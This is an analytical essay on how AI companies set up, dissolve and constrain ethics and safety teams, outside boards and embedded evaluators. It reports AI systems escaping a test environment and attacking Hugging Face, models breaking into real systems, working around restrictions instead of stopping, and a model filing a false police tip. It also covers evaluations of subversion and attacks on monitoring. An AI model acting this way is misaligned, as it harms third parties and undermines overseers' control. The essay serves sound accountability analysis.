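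Meta announced about 21,000 job cuts between November 2022 and March 2023, around a quarter of its workforce. Some of those cuts affected the Responsible AI team. But Meta split up the team eight months after the last announcement and reassigned its remaining members, so saving money is a poor explanation for that final step. Most of them went to a product group that Meta had created in February 2023 to catch up in generative AI. Competition probably explains that move, since Meta suddenly needed people who understood language models.

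Google's changes in 2021 followed a dispute with staff, at a time when the company was hiring. They had nothing to do with race or layoffs.

These comparisons don't show whether ethics teams suffer more than other staff who don't build or sell products. Meta's layoffs fell heavily on recruiters, for example, and nobody concluded that Meta had turned against recruitment. In a downturn, companies tend to protect the jobs that bring in revenue. Ethics staff told Ahlawat and colleagues the same thing, and several of them lost their jobs shortly before or after their interviews. Managers at one company laid off a senior full-time ethics employee but evidently still saw some value in the work, because they informally asked a volunteer to continue some of it without pay.

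There is also a reasonable case for splitting up a central team. Both studies found that ethics staff did better when they were involved early, and those inside product or engineering groups learned more about upcoming releases. Meta could say it was moving people to where they would be most useful. But the staff it moved, like the "champions" in Microsoft's product groups, would probably answer to managers responsible for shipping products.

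### OpenAI's teams began without a scandal

If ethics teams fail because companies create them to quiet a scandal, teams created for other reasons should last longer. OpenAI's safety teams are a partial test of this. The company created several of them because its leaders and researchers expected future AI to be dangerous, and most were not responses to a particular incident.

OpenAI started its **Superalignment** team in July 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team, which was promised a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024 both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would integrate the work more deeply across its research. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing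 power.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team advised the company on how prepared it and the world were for artificial general intelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. He said he wanted more freedom to publish, and that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready.

**Mission Alignment** is the doubtful case. OpenAI announced the team in September 2024, amid senior departures and public arguments about whether the company had abandoned its founding purpose. Its six or seven members worked to explain the company's mission to staff and the public. In February 2026 OpenAI reassigned them, calling this a routine reorganisation, and made their leader, Joshua Achiam, its chief futurist.

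OpenAI's **Preparedness** team tested whether new models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI created the team in 2023, according to *Állítólag újabb biztonsági csapatot oszlatott fel az OpenAI*, a Hungarian article in PCWPlus on the Financial Times's reporting. It examined risks such as cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, and systems that escape control or improve themselves. Its job was more defined than those of the other teams because OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tied its findings to release decisions.

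Superalignment lasted ten months and Mission Alignment about seventeen. Chowdhury ran Twitter's team for twenty-one months, and Meta's lasted about four years. Teams that did not originate in a scandal therefore lasted no longer, and a team's origin seems to matter less than the previous section's comparison of Microsoft and Google might suggest. This is weak evidence, since all the short-lived teams without a scandal belonged to one company, which was growing and reorganising very quickly. But it counts against the idea that sincere founders are enough to make a team last. Superalignment was short-lived even though few companies have announced a safety team with a more specific promise of resources.

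Three of the four teams also ended or were reorganised when a leader left or changed jobs. In some cases the departure may have caused the change, and in others it may have resulted from a conflict the team had already lost. Either way, OpenAI had made the work depend more on a person than on a procedure.

### Safety moves into research

In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving the company, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Wired reported that Mark Chen, the chief research officer, explained the new arrangement in a memo to staff. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader.

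The merger has the advantage Google claimed in 2024 when it moved responsibility teams closer to its models. During training, researchers make many of the choices that determine how a model behaves, and a safety team that first sees the finished model can only test it and add filters. But when a safety test delays an improvement, Glaese can now settle a disagreement that might once have reached the company's top management.

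In the same month, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, reached the open internet and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Safety teams exist to prevent this sort of failure, so we might expect OpenAI to have strengthened them.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the attack (relayed in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Senior staff in existing teams took over the work, with different people responsible for biological risks and cybersecurity, and apparently nobody lost a job. The company described the change as streamlining before a public share offering.

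OpenAI denied the main claim. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said the next day. The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

Both accounts describe specialists who are each responsible for a different danger, but they disagree about whether those specialists still form a team. Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture, while OpenAI's answer implies that Jain does. This matters because a danger can fall under more than one specialty. For example, a model that leaves its test environment and attacks another company is both a cybersecurity problem and a failure of control. If Jain has the time and authority to put the specialists' findings together, OpenAI may have lost little more than the team's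 name. If the specialists mostly answer to their separate research groups, the Financial Times's description is closer to the truth. Neither account shows which is the case.

The timing also doesn't show that the attack caused the reorganisation, because OpenAI was already merging safety with research that month and preparing to sell shares. But the timing is strong evidence against any simple rule that an incident makes a company build up its safety teams. OpenAI's more visible responses were to ask METR, an independent research organisation that tests AI models, to audit the incident, and to tighten the security of its own testing.

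### Dismissals and a resignation

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had both worked on its investigation of the attack, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. Korbak had also been METR's technical contact for the audit. The company said the three had mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes the dispute that followed.

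Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. In a joint letter, the three denied leaking to the press about how well OpenAI could monitor its latest model. They also feared that the company would use their dismissal to restrict outside auditors.

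OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. It has not published the details, so nobody outside the company can tell who is right, though an employer can have good reasons for keeping such matters private. METR's access did not end, since OpenAI announced in November that METR would be one of its embedded assessors.

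The effect on colleagues may not depend on who is right. The three wrote that current employees were afraid to speak up. They had an interest in saying so, but staff at other companies had described a similar fear to Ali and colleagues years earlier. An employee who must persuade a powerful colleague to delay a launch will notice what happened to the last person who dealt closely with outside critics. If OpenAI's rules on sharing information with auditors are clear and it applied them fairly, publishing the rules would help.

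David Robinson resigned in the same week. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he argued that the company had succeeded by trial and error, and that this method becomes more dangerous as AI grows more capable. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports that his evidence included OpenAI's failure to stop its AI from going rogue during testing.

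Robinson called his colleagues smart and hard-working, but thought that a company which "sprints from one launch to the next" could not take enough care. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, where several layers of protection and slow planning keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. A week later he told NPR that the culture at OpenAI was "broken", as Simon reported in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026).

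OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving the live monitoring of its models. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports both sides, and adds that in the same week OpenAI shelved the launch of a model that had failed the company's safety tests.

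That cancelled launch is the best evidence against Robinson, because a company that cared only about speed would have released the model. But most of OpenAI's reply concerns tools and outsiders, while his complaint was about how much time and attention its own staff can give each launch. Better monitoring would have helped with the Hugging Face attack, but it would do little about a schedule that leaves staff too rushed to think about the results they read. Robinson prepared the safety reports for a dozen launches, so he saw that schedule more closely than most critics, though others on the team may have found the pace manageable.

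## Outside boards, councils and embedded assessors

Employees who report a problem depend on the company for their next promotion, and sometimes for permission to speak about it. Outsiders have less to lose, so the public gives their approval more weight. A company in trouble therefore has a reason to invite outsiders in, but it may also prefer to give them little power.

### What makes an outside body independent

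Outside reviewers, like internal ones, may go easy on whoever pays them or can dismiss them, and a company that appoints its own reviewers can choose lenient ones. Winecoff (2024), in *What Today's AI Companies Can Learn from the Fall of Enron*, recalls that the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Staff of the two firms also celebrated birthdays in the office and went on holiday together. Friendships like these can compromise an auditor even if it refuses the fee.

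Reviewers also need access to the relevant information and the freedom to publish what they find. A reviewer who sees only what the company chooses to show may write an honest report that misses the main danger. Even with full access, a reviewer who can't publish anything may help the company, as a consultant would, but can't help anyone else judge it.

Even a well-informed public report may change nothing. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, call an ethics office symbolic unless it has power, meaning that it can get other parts of the organisation to do what they otherwise wouldn't. Drawing on organisational research from 1971, they say a unit has power if it helps the organisation cope with uncertainty, is hard to replace, and is central enough that removing it would seriously disrupt the rest. These conditions don't depend on the members' good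 intentions. We can therefore test any outside board by asking what would stop working the day after the company closed it.

### Three boards that ended early

In 2015 the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients so that it could test Streams, an app that warns doctors of kidney injury. New Scientist revealed the scale of the transfer in 2016. The same year DeepMind appointed nine unpaid Independent Reviewers for its health business. They could examine its work, commission outside experts and publish an annual report, but they could not stop a project. Britain's data-protection regulator ruled in July 2017 that the hospitals had broken the law.

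In their second report, in June 2018, the reviewers pressed DeepMind on how it would make money from health and how close it was to its parent company. That November, Google announced that the Streams team would join a new division, Google Health, and the panel ended. DeepMind said that a panel designed for a British business was unlikely to suit a global one. That may be true, but the reviewers lost their role just as the ties to Google they had been asking about became much closer.

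Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later. The council was supposed to advise on hard cases under the AI Principles, such as face recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against council member Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew.

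The quarrel over membership distracted from a worse problem, the council's lack of power. As Biddle and colleagues point out, the members were volunteers who would have met four times a year and made recommendations that Google's developers were free to ignore. Eight widely admired members would have had the same powers. No product depended on the council, so Google suffered only some embarrassment from closing it.

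Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018, though no scandal at the company had prompted it. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it. In spring 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

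Axon's board had no veto, but the company benefited from its members' reputations, and they could end that by resigning. Their resignation seems to have achieved what their vote had not. But members can resign only once, and it works only while the public is paying attention. In December 2025, six years after the board had advised against it, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing face recognition on Axon body cameras.

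### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions to remove or keep particular posts on its social networks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced the plan in November 2018, after long criticism over election interference and the Cambridge Analytica affair. The board began taking cases in October 2020.

The funding of Meta's Oversight Board is better protected than that of any board described so far. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and added $150 million in 2022. Trustees approve the board's budget and can remove a member for breaking its code of conduct, but not for a decision Meta dislikes. However, Meta chose the first trustees and co-chairs and helped choose the first members, so the board was not independent when it started.

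Meta must carry out the board's decision on an individual post unless doing so would break the law. The board can also recommend changes to the rules, which Meta must answer but may reject. In February 2024 it recommended changing Meta's rule on manipulated media. The board called the rule incoherent, partly because it covered only AI-made videos that showed people saying things they had not said. Two months later Meta announced that it would label a much wider range of AI-generated content.

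The board can overrule Meta on individual posts, but Meta doesn't need its consent to change the rules that cover billions of them. In January 2025, Meta ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. That April the board criticised Meta for acting hastily and for publishing nothing about any human-rights checks it had done beforehand.

The board cut staff in 2024, and in the long run it needs Meta to put more money into the trust. But in January 2026 it was still expanding its work and took up its first case about a permanent account ban. By then it had outlasted Meta's big layoffs and the Responsible AI team. The trust probably helped, since Meta can't simply take back money it has given away when it wants to save. The board also never had the authority to delay a product, which made it easier for Meta to tolerate.

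### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is an outside body only in a loose sense, because its members are directors of the company. OpenAI created it in May 2024, less than two weeks after the leaders of the Superalignment team resigned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, sat on the committee until that September, when OpenAI gave it the power to delay a launch and made Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, its chair. The timing suggests that the resignations prompted the committee, but OpenAI announced it along with the training of its next major model and may have wanted one anyway.

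The committee's powers became much harder to remove in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change, and in return OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- The committee belongs to the foundation, and oversees safety and security throughout the company.
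- It can require safeguards, and can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- Its chair may not sit on the company's board but may attend that board's meetings.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

No other body in this section has as much formal authority. The well-being council that OpenAI set up in the same month, for example, can only advise. OpenAI also made these promises to state officials, so it would risk a lawsuit if it dropped them, whereas Google could delete its AI Principles by publishing a blog post.

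It is unclear whether the committee has ever used its strongest power. In November 2025 Kolter told the Associated Press that it could ask OpenAI to delay a release until safeguards were in place, but he would not say whether it had ever halted one. The committee also has ties, through the foundation, to the company it oversees. At the time of the agreements, nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The foundation held about a quarter of the company, so a delay that lowered OpenAI's value would make the foundation poorer.

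By November 2026 the committee also had a role in outside assessments of OpenAI. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, describes this role in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. According to the announcement, outside assessors can take disputes over access or redactions to the committee. The committee will also receive the complete text of Transluce's findings, so it will be able to compare what the assessors wrote with what OpenAI let them publish.

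### From final tests to a desk in the office

Outside testers of AI models used to get a short time with a nearly finished product. OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of deception, cyberattacks and the ability to work alone for long periods. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asks readers not to think of it as having audited GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and describes its early work on them as informal pilots or research collaborations done under non-disclosure agreements.

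An embedded assessor works inside the company instead, with some of the access its staff have. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of a finished model could have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the danger arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst failures could happen while only the company's own staff are using a model. The risk then depends partly on the company's monitors and on how people respond to a warning, which testers who receive a finished model don't see.

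### Six days in October

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July one of Anthropic's smaller models had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the police complained that the company took two months to find and report it. Anthropic judged the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

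Six days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving six METR staff employee-like access. Someone who knew only these two dates would probably conclude that the embarrassment had led Anthropic to bring in the assessors.

The disclosure could not have caused the arrangement, which already existed. METR staff had worked at Anthropic since 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly committed the company to embedded evaluators. The disclosure may have affected when Anthropic made its announcement, or how many people noticed it.

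The incidents of the summer are better candidates. After OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes a misunderstanding with a testing partner that had left the test environment connected to the internet. Britain's AI Security Institute reported another incident on 4 August. By the end of August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was planning an independent review by METR. In September Anthropic signed an agreement that let METR read records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who could share confidential information with METR.

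The incidents clearly caused that review, because without them METR would have had nothing to investigate. It is less clear that they caused the wider access. In a November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) already planned regular assessments of whole companies instead of single models, and it had reviewed an Anthropic risk report the month before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR examine their most capable internal models. The Decoder reported that Amodei was also calling for mandatory outside testing in June 2026 and wanted a government agency to be able to block dangerous models.

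So METR and Anthropic were already moving in this direction before the summer. The incidents probably made the access deeper and brought it forward, perhaps by a good deal, since no earlier exercise put six outsiders in the office with employee-like access.

OpenAI's case is more mixed. Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" on 12 September, after details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field and Anthropic had made its own pledge. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, treats the promise as a reply to Anthropic. Both companies also signed an accord at the White House in which AI developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI therefore faced its own scandal, a rival's pledge and government expectations within a few weeks, and outsiders cannot tell how much each influenced its promise. Competition does not usually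 push companies towards more scrutiny, and it had helped to break up several of the internal teams described earlier.

### Who may redact, delay and publish

On 16 November OpenAI named its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each has its own agreement, so some terms in the right-hand column of the table don't apply to every assessor.

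| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Six staff, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams | Agreed separately with each; Transluce can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
| **Redaction** | Anthropic can require it within preset categories, and decides what falls into them | OpenAI can ask for the removal of confidential information, but in Apollo's case not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
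| **Delay or veto** | Anthropic can't veto findings | OpenAI can request a delay |
| **Publication** | METR publishes its results, and can reveal whether redactions affected them | Assessors publish their own reports, but Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) is the main source for the Anthropic column. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

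Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to subvert the company's controls. METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to study how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for more than $5 billion, which would suggest that it isn't desperate to please the company.

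Under Apollo's terms, if an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important in conversation, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. The rule reasonably protects OpenAI against gossip and misunderstandings, but it also means that an employee who wants to warn the public through an assessor needs either the company's cooperation or a document.

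Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that the industry has no standards for such work yet, and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

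Mowshowitz thinks we should welcome the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the partners are credible. He thinks we should also say plainly that it falls short of what Altman promised, and he notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. On the available evidence, it seems to me that the programme does fall short, because most people would not call a six-week project with a fixed list of tests employee-like access. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, though the two sides have not settled the details.

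### What METR could and couldn't tell the public

On 5 November, METR published the first big report from inside Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. METR took no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models for the analysis. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews.

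METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice about redactions. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report lists the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss, which protects readers by at least letting them know how much they are taking on trust.

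In METR's study of four companies earlier that year, by contrast, redacted material was important to the conclusions only where the report said so. Part of the difference must come from the subject, since a company's rivals would most like to know how fast its research is moving and why. But assessors with deeper access will probably run into this more often, because a company is more likely to want a secret kept if it is useful for judging the company.

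A committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a reply of 4 December, White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to give the committee the full report or the missing information. She wrote that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Anthropic has argued publicly for slowing the AI race, so its worry about speeding up rivals may be sincere. But the redactions also protect its business, and outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more.

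METR's access was still useful because it allowed a correction that nobody could have made without seeing both the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. The public version, released in August, said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate only just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

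Preparing for an outside review can also be useful. In August, while assembling records for METR, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed. The batch contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no further cases as serious. METR had not yet investigated anything, but knowing that an outsider would read the records seems to have made Anthropic look more carefully, or at least gather them in one place.

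Earlier reviews had produced some smaller improvements. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. In a review published in May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version of a risk report along the lines they had discussed. None of this required a veto, though it did depend on the company being willing to listen.

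### Examiners the bank can dismiss

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not one, because it has close social ties to AI companies and too few people, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

METR had itself disclosed the social ties, including an office in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI laboratories. Gyges argues that an accountant with such connections would have to withdraw from an audit. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, shows why this matters, although METR, unlike Andersen, receives no fee that it might fear losing. The field is also small, and the people who can test a frontier model have often worked or studied with the people who build one. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said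 in October that access is of little use to reviewers who lack the right expertise. A rule strict enough to exclude everyone with friends at the laboratories might leave nobody competent to do the work.

The staffing objection is largely about money, and Anthropic could address it by admitting more evaluators. The company says it is already in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

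The objection about authority is much harder to answer. A bank can't dismiss its examiner, because the examiner works for the government, which has a legal right to be there. Anthropic invited METR and can withdraw the invitation. If it did, by the test of Biddle and colleagues, very little at the company would stop working. It would still train models and launch products. Its reputation would suffer, as Axon's did, and perhaps more after such a public commitment, but that is the only penalty.

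OpenAI gives Transluce far less access than Anthropic gives METR, but its arrangement gives the findings more authority in one respect, because they go unredacted to the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Transluce's findings might have a great deal of influence if the committee is willing to act on them.

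Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 December 2026 to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including who would pay for them and what they could see. If a government made that access a legal right, METR or its successor could publish an unwelcome report without worrying about losing it.

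## Withdrawn products and banned uses

A company can also respond to an incident by removing a feature or refusing to sell to one kind of customer. A review office needs money every year, and a manager can let it shrink without announcing anything, whereas a removed feature needs no funding and stays removed until somebody decides to restore it. That person will take the blame if the old embarrassment happens again.

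Reversals also tend to attract notice, as happened when Google deleted its ban on using AI for weapons. We might therefore expect withdrawals to last longer than teams, and several have.

### The missing gorillas

Google released its Photos app, which could label the people, places and things in a user's pictures, in May 2015. A couple of months later Jacky Alciné, a software developer, found that it had labelled photos of him and a friend, who are both Black, as "gorillas". Google apologised, stopped the app from labelling anything as a gorilla and promised to fix the problem.

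In May 2023 The New York Times tested image search in photo apps from Google, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, using 44 pictures of people, animals and everyday objects (*Google’s Photo App Still Can’t Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple’s*, 2023). Google Photos found cats and kangaroos but no gorillas, baboons, chimpanzees, orangutans or monkeys, although the collection contained all of them. Apple's app had the same gap. Both could find lemurs, which are primates but look much less like people. Amazon's app returned a mixture of primates for "gorilla", and Microsoft's found no animals of any kind.

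Two former Google employees told the newspaper that the original training data had contained too few photos of Black people and that too few employees had tried the feature before launch, mistakes that removing a label does not correct.

The block lasted, though. Margaret Mitchell, the former co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team, worked with the Photos team after the incident. She supported removing the label "at least for a while", but the block was still in place two years after Google fired her.

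Nobody appears to have published a comparable test since 2023, and the app has changed a great deal. In September 2024 Google let users search their photos in everyday language and began testing Ask Photos, a conversational search tool built on Gemini. *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature* (Shah, 2026) mentions complaints that Ask Photos struggles to find a picture of a monkey at the zoo. This is weak evidence that Google blocks such searches, because the same users complain that Ask Photos fails at other simple searches.

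Google still seems to block words on another subject, cannabis. According to Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026), a user found in August 2026 that neither Ask Photos nor the older search returned pictures for "weed" or "cannabis", although searching for "hemp" brought them up.

### Safety or avoidance?

Google told The New York Times that it had blocked monkeys and apes because the benefit "does not outweigh the risk of harm". Mitchell similarly argued that because billions of people use Google's services, even a mistake that affects one user in a billion will happen to somebody, and can do a lot of damage. Few people need to search for gorillas. The block is hard to fault as a response in the first week.

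That argument is weaker eight years later. Vicente Ordóñez, who studies computer vision at Rice University, speculated that Google and Apple could by then tell apes from people but didn't want to risk their reputations. The newspaper's test of Google Lens, a separate tool for searching the web with a picture, supports him. Lens did not name the gorilla in a photo, but it showed other photos of gorillas as matches. If the software can recognise gorillas, the block mostly protects Google from bad publicity.

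Blocking the label also prevents users from checking Google's statement that it had improved its technology by consulting experts and diversifying its images.

Blocking searches for primates does not stop a photo app from making other insulting errors. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), a man writes that Apple's app confused his late grandmother, a Black woman born in Ghana, with his wife's late dog.

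Google had a similar problem with its Nest home-security camera, which mistook some Black people for animals. A person who worked at Google at the time told The New York Times that the company caught the fault in internal testing and fixed it before customers had the product. This is only one anonymous account, but it is the best sign that Google learned something from the 2015 failure, which was partly due to too little testing. Removing the label from Photos could not have helped with Nest, because Google had to test the camera to find the fault.

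### Naming some companies and not others

Companies can also repair a system under public pressure. Face-analysis software provides the closest thing to a controlled test of whether public exposure makes them do so. For their study *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products in May 2017 that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The products came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++.

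Existing collections of faces were poorly suited to comparing error rates by skin type, because in some of them only about 5% of the people had darker skin. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own collection from photographs of members of parliament, of whom about 46% had darker skin and 45% were women. They then calculated separate error rates for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. Comparing results only by gender or only by skin type can miss a failure that mainly affects darker-skinned women.

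The researchers sent the three companies the results in December 2017, without telling any of them who the others were, and published all the names in February 2018. Each company therefore had some time to respond, and knew that customers would soon see its results beside its competitors'.

In August 2018 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same faces, and they published the results in 2019. They added two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and the smaller firm Kairos. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each product's error rates for the group it served worst and the group it served best.

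| Company | Named in the first study | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

All five products still performed worst on darker-skinned women in 2018. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of them and made no mistakes on lighter-skinned men.

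There is good evidence that the audit caused the improvements. All three named companies released new versions within about six months of seeing the results, and IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they did. Error rates fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 points for darker women but hardly changed for lighter men. Lighter men had little room for improvement, so their small change is weaker evidence than it seems, but general technical progress would be unlikely to produce such large gains in the group the study had highlighted. Allmendinger and colleagues cite the case as an example of disclosure giving companies a reason to reduce risk.

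The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker. Nobody had tested them in 2017, so they may have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. The researchers also did not choose at random which companies to name. They chose the original three partly for their market share and influence, and added Amazon because it was promoting face recognition to the police.

Kairos's chief executive had responded publicly to *Gender Shades* and seemed to take it seriously, yet the company still had a gap of 22.5 points. Perhaps knowing about the problem motivates a company less than being named in the results, or perhaps a small firm needed more time.

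IBM's figures show why outsiders should measure errors after a fix as well as before it. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women after its update, but it counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%.

The companies also fixed only what the auditors had measured, which was how well the software guessed a person's gender. Police use face recognition for a different task, deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms on this task and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African-American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of bias in image generators, reviews later research and reports that similar disparities persist in face recognition, age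 estimation and emotion recognition.

The audit's clearest effect was on the software. Raji and Buolamwini also listed some organisational changes after the audit, including Microsoft's Aether committee, which they dated to March 2018, but Microsoft had founded Aether two years earlier.

### Three announcements in four days

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union was campaigning against police use of Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service. It ran photographs of members of Congress through the service, which matched 28 of them to criminal mugshots. According to Privacy SOS, about 70 organisations, some Amazon shareholders and then Amazon employees asked the company to stop selling the service to the police. Amazon disputed the test and kept selling Rekognition to them. Andy Jassy, then head of Amazon's cloud business, was still defending police use in February 2020, according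 to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From Using Rekognition For One Year*.

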